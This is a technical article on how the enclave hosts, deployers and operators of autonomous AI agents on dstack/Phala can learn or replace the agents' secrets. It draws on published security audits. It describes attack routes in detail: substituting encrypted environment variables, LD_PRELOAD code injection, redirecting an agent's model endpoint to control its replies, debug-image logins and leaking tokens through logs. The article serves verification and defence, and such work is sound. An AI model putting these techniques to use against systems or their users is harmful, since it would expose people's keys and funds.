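A fresh quote shows only the current mode of the enclave that requested it. The rule covers the case where the same key was in memory last week, when the enclave was in debug mode and somebody could have copied it. SGX prevents this for sealed data by giving the two modes different keys. An agent whose key comes from a key service, or from a person who types it in, has no such protection from the processor. Its verifiers need to know both that the current enclave is in production mode and that the key has never been inside a debug enclave.

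## Environment variables and compose files: who knew the secret?

Most server programs receive their passwords and keys through environment variables, and agents usually do too. Phala's *Environment Variables*, a guide for customers of its cloud service, uses an OpenAI key and a Twitter key as examples. Someone outside the enclave has to supply these values, so that person knows them without using debug mode, a login or a log. Who else can learn them depends on where the deployer writes them down.

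### Secrets in the compose file

The worst place for a secret is the app-compose file. If a deployer writes `X_PASSWORD=tulip42` into the Docker configuration there, the host can read the password, because dstack doesn't encrypt the file and the host keeps it in the folder it shares with the virtual machine. Phala's cloud service stores the file too, so deleting the machine doesn't delete the password. According to Phala's 2026 documentation, the service can return a deleted machine's Docker configuration so that administrators can audit past deployments.

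A plain-text secret also interferes with verification. An outsider needs the exact file to recompute the compose hash, so a deployer who publishes the file also publishes the password. If the deployer redacts the password, the file no longer matches the hash. Even then, someone with the rest of the file could try likely passwords until the hash matched, which would work against a weak password like `tulip42` but not against a random 32-byte key.

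Phala tells customers never to put secrets in the compose file, but to write a placeholder such as `${TWITTER_API_KEY}` and supply the value separately. The file is then safe to publish.

### How dstack encrypts the values

The values travel to the enclave in an encrypted file. dstack uses X25519, a method by which two parties can agree on a shared secret over a public channel, and AES-GCM, a cipher that also detects changes to the encrypted text. zkSecurity describes the process:

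1. The deployer lists the variables' names in `allowed_envs` and enters their values in a client program, which can be a web page or a command-line tool.
2. The client asks the key service for the application's public encryption key. The key service signs its reply, so the client can check that the key is genuine.
3. The client puts all the names and values into one text and generates a temporary X25519 key pair.
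4. It combines the temporary private key with the application's public key. The result is a 32-byte shared secret, which the client uses to encrypt the text with AES-GCM.
5. The client sends the host the temporary public key, a random starting value for the cipher and the encrypted text. The host stores them together in a file named `.encrypted-env`.
6. When the virtual machine starts, it records the compose hash and then requests its keys from the key service. One of these is the private key for the variables.
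7. The machine combines that private key with the temporary public key from the file, which gives it the same shared secret, and decrypts the text.
8. It discards any variable whose name is not in `allowed_envs`, checks the format of the remaining values, and loads them for the application.

The two sides reach the same secret because the order of the calculation doesn't matter. Let G be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, a the application's private key and e the temporary private key. The public keys are A = aG and E = eG. The client computes eA and the machine computes aE:

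eA = e(aG) = a(eG) = aE

The host sees the public keys A and E but neither private key. There is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to derive the shared secret from A and E alone.

This protection depends on the client checking the signature in step 2. Otherwise, the host could substitute its own public key and read everything the deployer sent. The deployer also has to trust the key service, which could decrypt the file.

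### What the deployer still knows

According to Phala's FAQ, no one else, including the host's operating system, can access an encrypted variable. This is true of the encrypted file, but the deployer had the plain text before the client encrypted it.

Copies of the plain text often remain. Phala recommends that developers keep a `.env` file of their own values on their computers during development. Some deployers use Terraform, a tool that sets up servers from configuration files. Phala's plug-in for it can encrypt the values before sending them, but Terraform still saves the originals in its state file, which a colleague with access can read. Phala advises customers to keep the state file in encrypted remote storage or to encrypt the values before giving them to Terraform.

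The update procedure gives the deployer a reason to keep these copies. Phala's customers can't change just one encrypted variable, because each update replaces the whole set. Suppose an agent's model key, email password and wallet key are all variables. To replace an expired model key, the deployer has to supply the password and wallet key again. A deployer who had destroyed their copies to leave the agent in sole control couldn't make this update without also replacing the password and wallet key.

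As a workaround, Phala suggests that an application offer its own web interface for changing individual settings. An agent's developers could then update only the model key, but a verifier would have to read the interface's code to find out who can use it and what else it can change.

Encrypted environment variables are useful when the host and the deployer are different people. If the developers run the agent on their own server, they are also the host, and they already know the values because they typed them in.

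### The attestation covers names but not values

A verifier with the app-compose file can see that an agent accepts a variable called `WALLET_KEY` but cannot see its value, which is in the unmeasured `.encrypted-env` file.

Some of Phala's ordinary procedures depend on this separation. A customer can create a replica, a new machine with the same app-compose file, and give it a different database address without changing the compose hash. The customer can't add a new variable name this way, because the hash fixes the list of names. When a customer returns to an earlier version of the file, Phala keeps the machine's current secrets so that a password the customer has replaced doesn't come back. A verifier who sees the same compose hash twice therefore can't conclude that the agent had the same values both times.

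An early version of the FAQ from Phala gives a different impression. It links the attestation report to the Docker image hash, the container's initial arguments and the environment variables. A few lines of Docker configuration are enough to test this:

```yaml
image: example/agent:latest
command: --model-url ${MODEL_URL}
environment:
  - NETWORK=sepolia
  - WALLET_KEY=${WALLET_KEY}
```

| Line | What the compose hash covers | What can change without changing the hash |
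|---|---|---|
| `image` | The label `latest` | The software behind the label |
| `command` | The argument with its placeholder | The address of the model |
| `NETWORK` | The name and the value | Nothing |
| `WALLET_KEY` | The name and the placeholder | The key |

The statement is true of `NETWORK`, whose value is in the file, but false of `WALLET_KEY`. It is also unreliable for arguments, because Phala allows placeholders in the `command` line, and for images that the file identifies only by a label. Phala's current FAQ no longer includes it.

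Other platforms do measure some values. EigenCloud, a service for running applications in enclaves, includes a container's launch-time environment variables in the measurement and shows them in the attestation token. It therefore tells developers to keep secrets in a separate encrypted file. Google Cloud lets a Confidential Space program's author list the variables that an operator may set, much as `allowed_envs` does.

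Measuring a value helps when it isn't secret and outsiders need to know it, as with the address of the agent's language model. dstack lets applications add their own entries to RTMR3, so the agent could record `MODEL_URL` there before using it. It could also record the hash of a secret, if the secret is too random to guess, but this would show only that the secret had stayed the same, not who else had a copy.

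### One wallet and three ways to get its key

An agent with an Ethereum wallet can put the wallet's address in the report data of its quote and sign a message with the wallet's private key to prove that it has the key. It can do both whether the deployer supplied the key, the enclave generated it, or the program derived it from something the deployer supplied.

If the deployer made the key on a laptop and supplied it as `WALLET_KEY`, the deployer can still spend the money from that laptop, even if the quote is valid and the program never reveals the key. TEE_HEE dealt with a similar problem by changing its passwords, but the private key of an ordinary Ethereum account cannot be changed. The agent would have to generate a new wallet and move the money there, and the deployer could take it first.

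For a key pair generated inside the enclave, Phala's *Developer Guide* recommends putting the public key in the report data and signing outside data with the private key. A verifier then checks both the quote and the signature, but still has to read the code.

Verifiers should take particular care with a program that uses `WALLET_KEY` if somebody has supplied it and generates a key only if nobody has, because the program's measurement is the same in both cases. If `WALLET_KEY` is not in `allowed_envs` and the compose file doesn't set it, dstack discards any value that arrives under that name, so the program has to generate its own key. The verifier should still check that the program doesn't fetch a key from somewhere else, such as a remote database.

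EigenCloud's key service generates a mnemonic, a list of words from which software computes a wallet's keys. The enclave overwrites any mnemonic that the developer put in the settings. The developer therefore doesn't know the words, but everyone has to trust the key service.

The derived key is the easiest to misjudge because the program computes it inside the enclave. If the calculation uses only public information and a seed that the deployer supplied, the deployer can repeat it on any computer. Adding a salt, an extra input that makes the result different for each application, doesn't help if the deployer knows the salt too. In the examples below, ‖ joins two inputs, r is a random number that the enclave generates and keeps, and K is a secret from the key service. HMAC hashes a message together with a secret key.

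| How the program computes the wallet key | Can a deployer who knows the seed compute it too? |
|---|---|
| SHA256(seed) | Yes |
| SHA256(seed ‖ application identifier) | Yes, because the identifier is public |
| SHA256(seed ‖ r), where r has 4 bytes | Yes, after trying up to 4.3 billion values of r |
| SHA256(seed ‖ r), where r has 32 bytes | No |
| HMAC(K, seed) | Not without K |

The 4-byte case fails because the wallet's address is public, so the deployer can compute the address for each possible r until one matches. A 32-byte r has far too many possible values to try.

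Deriving the wallet key from K and a seed with HMAC lets an agent recover its wallet after moving to another machine, because the same inputs always produce the same key. But a later version of the application that receives K can also compute the wallet key and might send it to the deployer. A verifier therefore needs to know who can approve new versions before trusting such a wallet.

### A host can replace the variables

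The host can't read the deployer's values, but zkSecurity found that the host could replace them. It can get the application's public encryption key from the key service, encrypt its own values, and substitute them for the deployer's file. AES-GCM doesn't prevent this because it detects changes to an existing message, while the host can create a new message with a new temporary key pair.

The host doesn't learn the old values by doing so. It also can't change one variable and keep the rest, because they are all encrypted together, so it has to supply its own values for the others or leave them out. But it could restore an older encrypted file that it had saved. The machine could probably still decrypt that file, since the application's keys normally survive updates.

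The harm depends on which variables the agent accepts. If it accepts `WALLET_KEY`, the host can give it a wallet whose key the host knows, then take any money people send to the new address. If it accepts the address of its language model, the host can direct its requests to a server the host controls. The host could then read the agent's prompts and write the model's replies, which might be enough to make the agent send its money away, even if the wallet key was generated inside the enclave.

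The host can set only the variables listed in `allowed_envs`, which limits the damage. In zkSecurity's sample configuration, the only variable listed was an API key.

zkSecurity rated the problem as medium severity and suggested two remedies. dstack could require a digital signature on the encrypted file, or each application could check its own values. An agent's measured code could, for instance, contain the deployer's public key and reject any values that the deployer hadn't signed. Phala responded with a security guide and said it planned to add a launch token and a built-in way to authenticate the variables.

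Phala's *provisionCvm* documentation now defines the launch token as a secret of at least 32 bytes that a machine must have every time it starts. The app-compose file contains the token's hash, and a machine that requires a token will not start without the right one. A deployer who changes the token must also put the new hash in each machine's app-compose file before that machine next starts, which changes the compose hash.

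The launch token doesn't solve the problem that zkSecurity found. Phala acknowledges that its cloud service and the operator of the physical machine can both read the token, so the token protects only against people who know no more than what is in the public app-compose file. It would stop such a person from launching a copy of the agent with their own variables, but a malicious host already has the token and can still replace the variables.

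The shared folder also gave the host a narrower way to attack the machine's memory. The host could replace a configuration file with a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The machine followed the link when it copied the folder, so the host could make it copy parts of its own memory. The machine had no application keys or decrypted variables at that stage, and the copy stayed inside it, but zkSecurity was concerned that fragments, including random data used for security, might appear in error messages or public logs. Phala fixed this in the code.

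### Variables that load other code

Some environment variables change which code runs. On Linux, the system loads the library listed in `LD_PRELOAD` into a program before the program starts. Anyone who can set this variable and put a library where the system will find it can run their own code inside that program.

In finding 13 of the WhatsApp audit, Hess and colleagues reported that Private Processing's virtual machines read environment variables from a disk image supplied by the host, without validating the image or including it in a measurement. In the auditors' example, a Meta engineer with access to the host replaces the image with one that sets `LD_PRELOAD` and contains a malicious library disguised as a data file. The library runs with full privileges and replaces the main service with a version that sends users' requests to the engineer through the logs. WhatsApp users' phones still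 accept the attestation. The virtual machines with graphics processors had the same weakness.

The engineer in this example gains much more than someone who replaces an API key, because code with full privileges can read everything the enclave handles. A similar flaw in an agent's enclave would expose both passwords supplied from outside and a wallet key generated inside. Hess and colleagues rated the finding high severity and medium difficulty.

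Meta fixed it before launch. The machines now accept only a fixed set of variables, and each value can have at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Without a slash, a value can't contain the path to a file in another folder. Trail of Bits says the system also checks for dangerous variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`. For the long term, the auditors advised Meta to stop passing outside data through environment variables and to use configuration files that the programs read themselves.

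In dstack, the host can set `LD_PRELOAD` only if the deployer has listed it in `allowed_envs`. zkSecurity warned that a malicious deployer could list `LD_PRELOAD` or other variables that affect how the machine starts, such as `PATH`, which tells the system where to look for programs, and those whose names begin with `DOCKER_` or `COMPOSE_`. dstack loads all permitted variables before it runs its start-up script, so they can change what the script does.

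An outsider can detect this because the attested file lists the variable names. Phala responded by adding to its documentation. Anyone checking the names should also look for variables that carry login keys, which Phala's standard start-up script accepts.

### Images that change while the hash stays the same

When an app-compose file names an image by a movable tag, such as `latest` in the example above, whoever controls the registry can replace the agent's software. The new code runs in the agent's container after a later start, with access to the agent's variables and keys.

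The risk is greater with a private registry because the machine needs a username and password to download from it. If these are encrypted variables, the host can replace them. zkSecurity warned that an attacker could combine the two weaknesses.

If somebody uploads different software under the name `agent:1.0`, a compose file that refers to `agent:1.0` stays the same, and so does its hash. In a guide to approving updates on a blockchain, Phala notes that editing an image's label, for example to `agent:1.1`, changes the compose hash. That is true, but it doesn't support Phala's conclusion that nobody can "sneak a new image under an old allowlisted hash".

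Naming an image by its hash, as in `agent@sha256:<hash>`, avoids this weakness because Docker rejects a download that doesn't match the hash. Phala recommends such names, but a verifier has to check that the deployer used them.

An environment variable can also set which image runs. Phala's FAQ suggests that customers who want to save money by running many containers in one virtual machine set each image's name or version through a variable. If an agent's compose file contained `image: ${AGENT_IMAGE}`, the compose hash would cover the placeholder but not its value, so the deployer could change the software by supplying a new value. A malicious host could do the same by replacing the variables.

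### Changed scripts and the test key service

The test key service in dstack released keys regardless of the compose hash, so a malicious host could add its own pre-launch script. zkSecurity rated the finding medium severity, but such a script gets almost complete access.

By the time the script runs, the machine has received its keys, unlocked its encrypted disk and decrypted its variables. The script has full privileges and can open network connections, so it can send out the deployer's passwords and anything the agent has saved, including a wallet key that the enclave generated and never revealed. Only a key the agent had kept solely in memory would be safe, because the restart would erase it.

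The added script changes the compose hash, so a verifier who requested a quote while the script was in place could notice. But the host could copy the secrets, restore the original file and restart the agent, and the next quote would look normal.

zkSecurity recommended that the default set-up require rules about which compose hashes may receive keys. It also suggested limiting the script's privileges and the operations it can perform. Phala answered with documentation about the risk.

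A production deployment can use a blockchain contract to limit which compose hashes receive keys and which physical machines may run the application. A host then can't add a script unless the contract's owner approves the new hash. But the owner may be the deployer, who can use an ordinary private key to approve a script that reads the agent's secrets. Phala also supports contracts that require several people's approval, impose a waiting period or leave the decision to a vote.

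Phala's cloud service attaches a standard pre-launch script to every deployment unless the customer supplies another, so having one is not suspicious in itself. The standard script has gone through many versions, and running machines keep the one they started with until somebody redeploys them. A verifier therefore has to compare the script in the app-compose file with the right published version, and read any script that differs from it.

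## SSH, consoles and open ports: can the operator log in?

Memory encryption protects a confidential VM only from the outside. Programs inside the VM, including a login shell, need unencrypted data, so the processor decrypts memory for them. An operator who can log in as root, the account with full privileges, can therefore read an agent's secrets with ordinary Linux commands.

On dstack, many of those secrets are in files. According to zkSecurity, the set-up program saves the keys it gets from the key service, including the one that unlocks the encrypted disk, to `/dstack/.appkeys.json`. It writes the decrypted environment variables to a second file. Root can read both files. A wallet key that exists only in memory takes slightly more work to get, because the operator has to copy the memory of the agent's process, which Linux normally lets root do.

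The quote stays genuine even if the operator logs in, because the measurements cover what the machine loaded as it started, and dstack's standard entries don't include logins or typed commands. Programs in a dstack machine get quotes and derived keys through a local socket, `/var/run/dstack.sock`. An operator with root access can use the same socket to request a quote with their own public key in the report data. A verifier would then accept that key as the agent's.

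### Production and development images

dstack's developers build both versions of its operating system from one base recipe. The production image leaves out SSH servers, login prompts and most debugging tools. The development image adds them, along with text editors and network utilities, so that developers can fix problems without rebuilding anything. Phala labels the two `dstack-<version>` and `dstack-dev-<version>`, and recommends against the second for production.

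The two versions share their firmware, kernel and temporary filesystem, and differ only in the root filesystem. On otherwise identical machines, only RTMR2 should therefore differ. The compose hash doesn't change, because the app-compose file doesn't name an operating system image. Someone who checks only that an agent runs the published app-compose file will accept it on either image.

### How a deployer gets a login on Phala Cloud

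Phala customers who choose a development image when they create a virtual machine can log in to it with an SSH key. Phala automatically copies every key saved in the customer's account into each new machine, and the customer can add one more key for that machine alone. The `phala ssh` command then connects through the public gateway.

The machine copies the keys only when it first starts. To add one later, the customer has to update the application and put the key in the `DSTACK_ROOT_PUBLIC_KEY` environment variable. `DSTACK_ROOT_PASSWORD` still sets the root account's password inside the machine, but it no longer provides a remote login because the SSH server has refused passwords since dstack 0.5.6.

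The standard pre-launch script applies these variables and removes them from the environment before the containers start, as Phala's *Encrypted Secrets* explains. That stops a compromised container from reading the root password. It also stops the agent's program from using its own environment to check whether somebody has a login.

Setting the variables doesn't install an SSH server, so finding their names in `allowed_envs` on a production image justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that anyone can log in. On a development image, they may let the host log in as well as the deployer, because the host can replace the encrypted variables. If `allowed_envs` includes `DSTACK_ROOT_PUBLIC_KEY`, a malicious host could substitute its own key, restart the machine and log in the same way as the deployer.

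### Recognising a development image

A user can recognize a development image from its measurement only by knowing which values belong to production images. Phala's verification program, `dstack-verifier`, doesn't determine by itself whether an image is meant for production. The user gives it the quote, the event log and the application's description of the virtual machine, which includes the hash of the operating system image. The program downloads that image from dstack's releases, calculates the measurements the image should produce and compares them with the quote. It also checks that hardware debug mode is off, but Phala leaves questions of policy to the user.

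An agent running on a released development image can pass this comparison, because the program calculates the expected values from whichever image the agent reports. The user still has to compare the image's hash with a list of acceptable production images. Other verifiers can have the same gap. The security company OpenZeppelin (2025) reviewed blockchain contracts that checked SGX and TDX quotes but made the comparison with a list of trusted measurements optional.

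A key service can make the comparison for everyone by refusing keys to images that are not on an approved list. dstack's deployment guide includes such a list in its production set-up and describes its development set-up as having no security guarantees.

The list matters even if the agent now runs on a production image. If the key service accepts both images, the deployer can start the agent on the development image, log in, copy its derived wallet key and then switch to the production image, a step Phala tells customers to take after debugging. The next quote has the right measurements, but if the deployer kept the same application, the agent still has the copied key.

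A deployer can avoid this by creating a separate application for production, as Turnkey requires of customers who want to debug. Otherwise, a verifier needs to know which images the key service has accepted in the past.

### Shells in the agent's own containers

A deployer can get a shell on a production image too, by including a shell in a container and opening a port. dstack's *SSH Over Gateway Example* runs an SSH server this way, with a root password that the deployer supplies in the variable `ROOT_PW`. The connection goes through the public gateway.

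Phala has published similar instructions for ttyd, a program that displays a terminal in a web page. The deployer adds it to the compose file, opens port 7681 and logs in as root. From the web terminal, the deployer installs an SSH client and connects to the virtual machine itself. That connection needs an SSH server outside the container, so it shouldn't work on a production image, but the web terminal will. dstack lists both methods as debugging tools unsuitable for production.

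The GPU instructions in the same collection of examples use an image named `dstack-nvidia-dev-0.5.4.1`. Its name suggests that it is a development image, so a developer who copies the command to run a language model in the enclave may get remote login without asking for it.

What someone can reach from a shell in a container depends on what the deployer has shared with that container. Normally it has its own files and can't see the rest of the machine. zkSecurity's audit reproduces a sample compose file that removes most of this separation for a Jupyter notebook, a web page in which people write and run code:

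| Line in the sample | Effect |
|---|---|
| `user: root` | The notebook runs as the container's root user |
| `"8888:8888"` | The notebook is available on port 8888 |
| `/:/host/` | The virtual machine's whole filesystem appears in the folder `/host` |
| `/var/run/dstack.sock` | Code in the notebook can request quotes and the application's derived keys |

A person using this notebook could read the application's keys from `/host/dstack/.appkeys.json`, even without an SSH server on the machine. The machine's operating system measurements would still match the production image.

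A verifier can find such a notebook by reading the app-compose file, but not by checking its hash. An open port isn't suspicious in itself, because an agent that serves the public needs one. The verifier has to look at each container's image and start command to see which program is behind the port. Shared folders and sockets are just as important. Anyone who can use Docker's socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, can start another container with the whole filesystem attached, even if the first container had very little access.

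### A tutorial that runs an agent from a browser

One of Phala's tutorials combines a development image with a code editor on an open port. It shows developers how to launch an agent that follows *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard meant to let strangers find and assess agents. The standard defines blockchain registries for agents' identities, their reputations and the results of outside checks, which may include checks of an enclave.

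The current version of Phala's *Deploy ERC-8004 Agent in 5 Minutes* specifies the image `dstack-dev-0.5.x` or newer. Developers launch VibeVM, a ready-made machine with a browser-based version of VS Code on port 8080. They sign in, open the editor's terminal, enter an API key in a settings file and start the agent's Python server. The agent then registers on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network.

Anyone who can sign in to the editor can probably get the agent's wallet key. Phala's *VibeVM*, in its October 2025 version, describes a user who can run commands as root without a password and can access the Docker and dstack sockets. One of its code samples requests an Ethereum wallet key through the dstack socket and prints the key to the screen. A developer at the terminal also knows the domain name and salt that the tutorial's agent uses to derive its wallet, a method described in Phala's *ERC-8004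 TEE Agent Template*, the documentation for the agent's code.

Phala prints a sample password in the tutorial and reminds readers to change it. If a developer forgets, anyone who finds the editor's address can sign in.

The quote from such a machine also wouldn't identify the agent's code. It would cover the development image and VibeVM's app-compose file, but VibeVM downloads the agent's code from GitHub, and the developer can edit it before starting the server. Even the repository's address is an encrypted variable. Two developers could therefore run different agents with the same measurements.

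The tutorial's verification step doesn't address either problem. The agent posts its attestation to TEERegistry, a contract that Phala adds to the standard's registries, and the reader confirms that the entry matches the agent's entry in the identity registry. This helps connect an attestation with the right agent, but Phala doesn't ask the reader to check which operating system image the agent uses or whether anyone can log in. Its documentation for the agent's code labels the step "Attestation + Code Measurement", which could lead readers to think the registry has also checked the Python code.

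The tutorial also doesn't warn against using this set-up in production, though Phala gives that advice elsewhere. The October 2025 VibeVM page says that confidential VMs "should be optimized for production", and a later version tells developers to move finished applications to a production machine. The documentation for the agent's code has separate instructions for testing in VibeVM and for launching.

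This is evidence of what Phala teaches, not of how any launched agent runs, because developers may follow the tutorial on the test network and then launch with different settings.

Phala has since published a safer guide, *Deploy Your ERC-8004 Agent in TEE* (2026). It specifies `dstack-0.5.x` or later, without "dev" in the name, and has no browser editor. The deployer chooses an exact version of the agent's code by its Git commit hash, which identifies the code at one point in its history. *ERC-8004*, Phala's list of its blog posts on the standard, dates the tutorial to October 2025 and the newer guide to January 2026.

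However, the deployer enters both the repository's address and the commit hash as encrypted secrets, so they could switch to a commit that opens a web terminal without changing the compose hash. Putting both values directly in the compose file would let a verifier see which code the agent is meant to run.

The agent in the newer guide can also run Python and shell code at a user's request. Phala describes this as secure, but a verifier should check how the agent isolates that code. If the code can reach the dstack socket or the agent's settings, someone could extract secrets through the chat window without logging in to the machine.

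### Login programs left in the production image

Choosing the production image helps only if its developers have removed every login route. zkSecurity found two sets of programs in dstack's production image that could have let a malicious host in, and rated both findings medium severity.

The first set could provide a login prompt on the serial console, a text connection between the virtual machine and QEMU on the host. dstack's build script deleted the files that normally start such a prompt, but left `agetty`, which displays the prompt, and `systemd-getty-generator`, which can create a login service when it detects a console. The auditors ran a script inside a production machine and confirmed that both were present but no login service was running.

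If a host had managed to start the service after boot, it might have obtained a root shell without changing the TDX measurements. The programs were already part of the measured image, so starting one of them later would not have changed the image's hash. Comparing the image with an approved list would not have helped, because the approved image contained the same programs.

The auditors knew of no way to start the login service through QEMU's control interface alone, so a host would have needed another vulnerability first. They recommended deleting both programs, and Phala responded by hardening the image further. It now lists the removal of terminal programs from production as fixed.

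The second finding concerned the QEMU guest agent, which is separate from dstack's own guest agent. It lets a host send commands to a virtual machine, including ones that read and write files or run programs. This is convenient on an ordinary server, where the host is trusted, but in a confidential VM it would give the host access to everything that memory encryption is meant to protect. dstack's developers had listed the agent in the base recipe, so both images contained it.

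The guest agent was not running by default. A rule in the operating system would start it as soon as a virtual device with a particular name appeared:

1. The host attaches a serial device named `org.qemu.guest_agent.0`.
2. The operating system recognises the name and starts the guest agent.
3. The host sends commands through the device.

The host could attach this device when launching the machine by adding three options to the QEMU command. But the machine's measurements cover its virtual hardware, so a verifier who checked them would notice the change. Attaching the device after boot would have avoided the measurements, but QEMU returned an error when the host tried, because dstack's virtual hardware had no free slot that accepted new devices while the machine was running.

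zkSecurity called this barrier brittle. If dstack's developers had later added a suitable slot for some unrelated reason, a host could have attached the device and taken over the machine. Phala removed the QEMU guest agent from the base image.

Phala addressed the findings in version 0.5.3 of the operating system, so a verifier's list of acceptable images should exclude earlier production releases as well as development images. The January 2026 guide's instruction to use `dstack-0.5.x` or later is too broad, since it could include versions 0.5.0 to 0.5.2 if a provider still offers them.

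### Keeping test machines away from production keys

Calimero Network runs a key service on Phala Cloud and a set of nodes on Google Cloud, all in confidential VMs. Its *Operational Runbooks* describes three versions of the node image, `debug`, `debug-read-only` and `locked-read-only`, and Calimero publishes the expected measurements for each. A key service set to the locked version releases keys only to nodes with matching measurements, so an operator who starts a debug node by mistake doesn't get production keys.

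This prevents an operator from copying a key on a development machine and then switching to production, but it depends on the `ENFORCE_MEASUREMENT_POLICY` setting. Calimero says the setting must be on in production, because the key service doesn't validate quotes when it is off.

It is less clear that nobody can log in to a locked node. Calimero doesn't say that the locked version disables SSH, and its instructions for checking a locked node begin by logging in over SSH to read the measurements. If that login works, the operator has some access to the production node, and what they can read depends on the account's privileges. A verifier would need to inspect the image before relying on the word "locked".

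Red Hat has worked on removing SSH from the image itself. *Disable features that may compromise guest* is a completed development task for version 1.7.0 of OpenShift sandboxed containers, a product that runs containers inside virtual machines. To finish the task, the developers had to make sure SSH was off, review cloud-init and disable its risky features. Cloud-init is a common program that configures a new virtual machine with data from the cloud provider. It can create user accounts and install SSH keys, so a malicious host that controls the data could use it to give itself a login.

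Disabling SSH in the underlying image removes a route the host could exploit. The software's owner can still add the SSH container from Red Hat's debugging guide, so a verifier must also check the attested policy.

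## Logs: can the operator read what the agent prints?

An operator who can't log in to an agent's machine may still be able to read what the agent prints. Most of this output is harmless, but one line containing a wallet key or an access token can give anyone who reads it access to the agent's money or account.

### How text leaves an enclave

Code in an SGX enclave can't call the operating system directly, so it has to pass any text it prints to the ordinary program that launched it, which writes the text to a screen or file. The operator controls that program and can read everything it receives. Software that adapts ordinary programs to SGX makes these outside calls automatically, so a developer may not notice that a print statement sends text out of the enclave. No flag in the attestation quote shows what the code prints.

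Text printed inside a confidential VM stays there until something sends it out, which dstack can do in two main ways. Its guest agent can serve the containers' output, which includes whatever the AI agent prints. The serial console carries the VM's own messages, such as start-up and image download progress, according to Phala's *Check Logs*. A customer can read both with the `phala logs` command, which Phala says also covers the VM's own output and error channels.

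### From an error message to the operator's screen

Suppose an agent has changed the password of its social media account inside the enclave, so the deployer no longer knows it. The service has given the agent a token to use instead of the password. One evening the agent tries to renew its login while the service is overloaded:

1. The agent sends a request with the token in a header named `Authorization`.
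2. The service replies with error 503, which means that it is temporarily unavailable. It hasn't rejected the token, which still works.
3. The agent's HTTP library turns the reply into an error object. Some libraries, including Axios for JavaScript, attach the original request and its headers to this object.
4. The agent's code prints the whole object, because its developer wanted enough detail to diagnose failures.
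5. Docker adds the text to the container's log.
6. The deployer wonders why the agent has stopped posting and runs `phala logs`. Because `public_logs` is on, the command returns the log:

```
Login renewal failed: 503 Service Unavailable
request: POST /session/renew
headers: { Authorization: 'Bearer tk_8d41f0c2...' }
```

The deployer can now act as the agent until the token expires or the agent cancels it. The agent's quote is still valid, and every program has worked as its developers intended.

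Software other than the agent can also write secrets to the logs. SPIRENS's *Security considerations*, from an open-source server project unrelated to enclaves, warns that two common proxy programs, Traefik and eRPC, occasionally log request headers that contain tokens. It advises searching the logs for words such as "Authorization" before sharing them, but there is no time to do that when people can watch a log live.

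EigenCloud's *Security Best Practices* tells developers to treat secrets as plain text once the enclave has decrypted them, and to avoid logging them. This is sound advice, but a developer who follows it can still use a library that prints a secret when something fails.

### The defaults

zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack found that the host could read all containers' output by default. The auditors rated this low severity but said it undermined the confidentiality people expect from an enclave. They were concerned about secrets printed by mistake and about side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from indirect evidence. They recommended turning off the host's access by default, and Phala planned to do so in production images.

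Phala's cloud service still made logs public by default almost a year later. In May 2026, Phala's *deploy*, the reference page for its command-line tool, gave "true" as the default for `--public-logs`. Phala's *Provision DStack app* gave the same default for deployments through its programming interface. Phala's *Production Checklist* also says that the service treats logs as public unless customers change the setting. Phala's five-item summary of its fixes after the audit doesn't include a new log default. dstack's production image may have changed separately, but that probably wouldn't help a customer whose deployment tool sets `public_logs` to true.

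The programming interface also had a riskier default. If neither the request nor the image's name specified whether to use a development image, Phala used one. A deployer could then log in and read the output regardless of the `public_logs` setting.

Developers who use another company's tools may get the same log setting. NEAR, a blockchain project, offers Shade Agents, a framework for running agents in enclaves. As of March 2026, NEAR's *Security Considerations* says that the framework's command-line tool deploys agents with public logs on, and tells developers not to print anything sensitive while the logs are public. NEAR also recommends that the blockchain contract behind an agent limit what the agent can do, so that somebody who extracts the agent's private key can't withdraw the funds. Those limits would also reduce the damage if the agent printed its key to a log.

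"Public" has meant different things at different times. In March 2025, Phala said that people could work out a log's address from the machine's instance ID, which appeared in its public endpoints. The September 2026 version of Phala's *Public Logs* allowed anyone with the address to read the log without signing in. By November, a new version of Phala's *Public Logs* described tighter rules:

| Phala's documentation | Container logs with `public_logs` on | Container logs with `public_logs` off |
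|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anyone who has or works out the address | Nobody, unless the deployer sets up a log viewer |
| September 2026 | Anyone with the address | No address in the dashboard |
| November 2026 | Members of the customer's workspace, and anyone they give a temporary link | Requests fail |

A temporary link must be opened within 300 seconds, but the stream can then run for up to an hour. The new rules keep out strangers who guess an address, but members of the deployer's team can still get a new link whenever they like.

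Phala tightened the rules on who can read an agent's logs without requiring any change to the agent's app-compose file. The compose hash covers the log flag, but Phala's cloud service determines who can read the logs at a given setting. A verifier could therefore have seen the same hash in September and November even though different people could read the logs.

### What `public_logs` tells a verifier

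If the attested app-compose file has `public_logs` on, a verifier should assume that the operator can read everything the containers print.

The verifier has to read the code to find out whether the logs include a secret. This means checking what the agent prints, what its libraries put into their errors, and what the other containers print. Searching only for places where the agent prints its wallet key would miss lines like the one in the example above, which printed an error object and didn't mention the token by name. An agent may also print secrets deliberately, as in TEE_HEE's planned release of its credentials.

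Many programs print more when an environment variable such as `DEBUG` is set. A sample command in Phala's reference page sets `DEBUG=true` for a machine it labels as production. If `DEBUG` is in `allowed_envs`, the deployer can turn on detailed logging without changing the compose hash, and a malicious host could do the same by replacing the variables. A careful verifier therefore assumes that logging is set to the most detailed level the code allows.

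Turning `public_logs` off changes the compose hash, and Phala restarts the machine to apply it, but this doesn't protect secrets that people have already read. If an agent printed its wallet key while the logs were public, the wallet is still compromised. Turning the flag on can also expose earlier output, because Docker usually keeps a container's output until somebody removes the container. A verifier who finds the flag off therefore needs to know whether it was on before, and whether a later version of the file could turn it on.

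### Routes that stay open when the flag is off

The flag controls container logs only. Phala says that turning it off does not affect the serial console or the logs from QEMU.

The pre-launch script can leak secrets to the serial console. In the version that zkSecurity examined, the service that runs this script had already loaded the decrypted environment variables, and dstack sent the service's output to both the system's internal journal and the console. If a developer debugging the script added `set -x`, a shell option that prints each command with its variables filled in, a command that uses the agent's API key would print the key to the console, even with `public_logs` off. The script can also send the host a message directly with dstack's `notify-host` command, which normally reports start-up progress. A verifier can detect both problems by reading the script, which is in the app-compose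 file.

Deployers who turn off public logs often still want to read the logs. Phala's *Private Log Viewer* shows how to do this with Dozzle, a program that displays container logs on a web page. The deployer adds Dozzle as another container, opens port 8080 and signs in with a password. This keeps strangers out, but the deployer can read as much as before, so an agent's followers gain little from `public_logs: false` if the same file also installs a viewer for the deployer.

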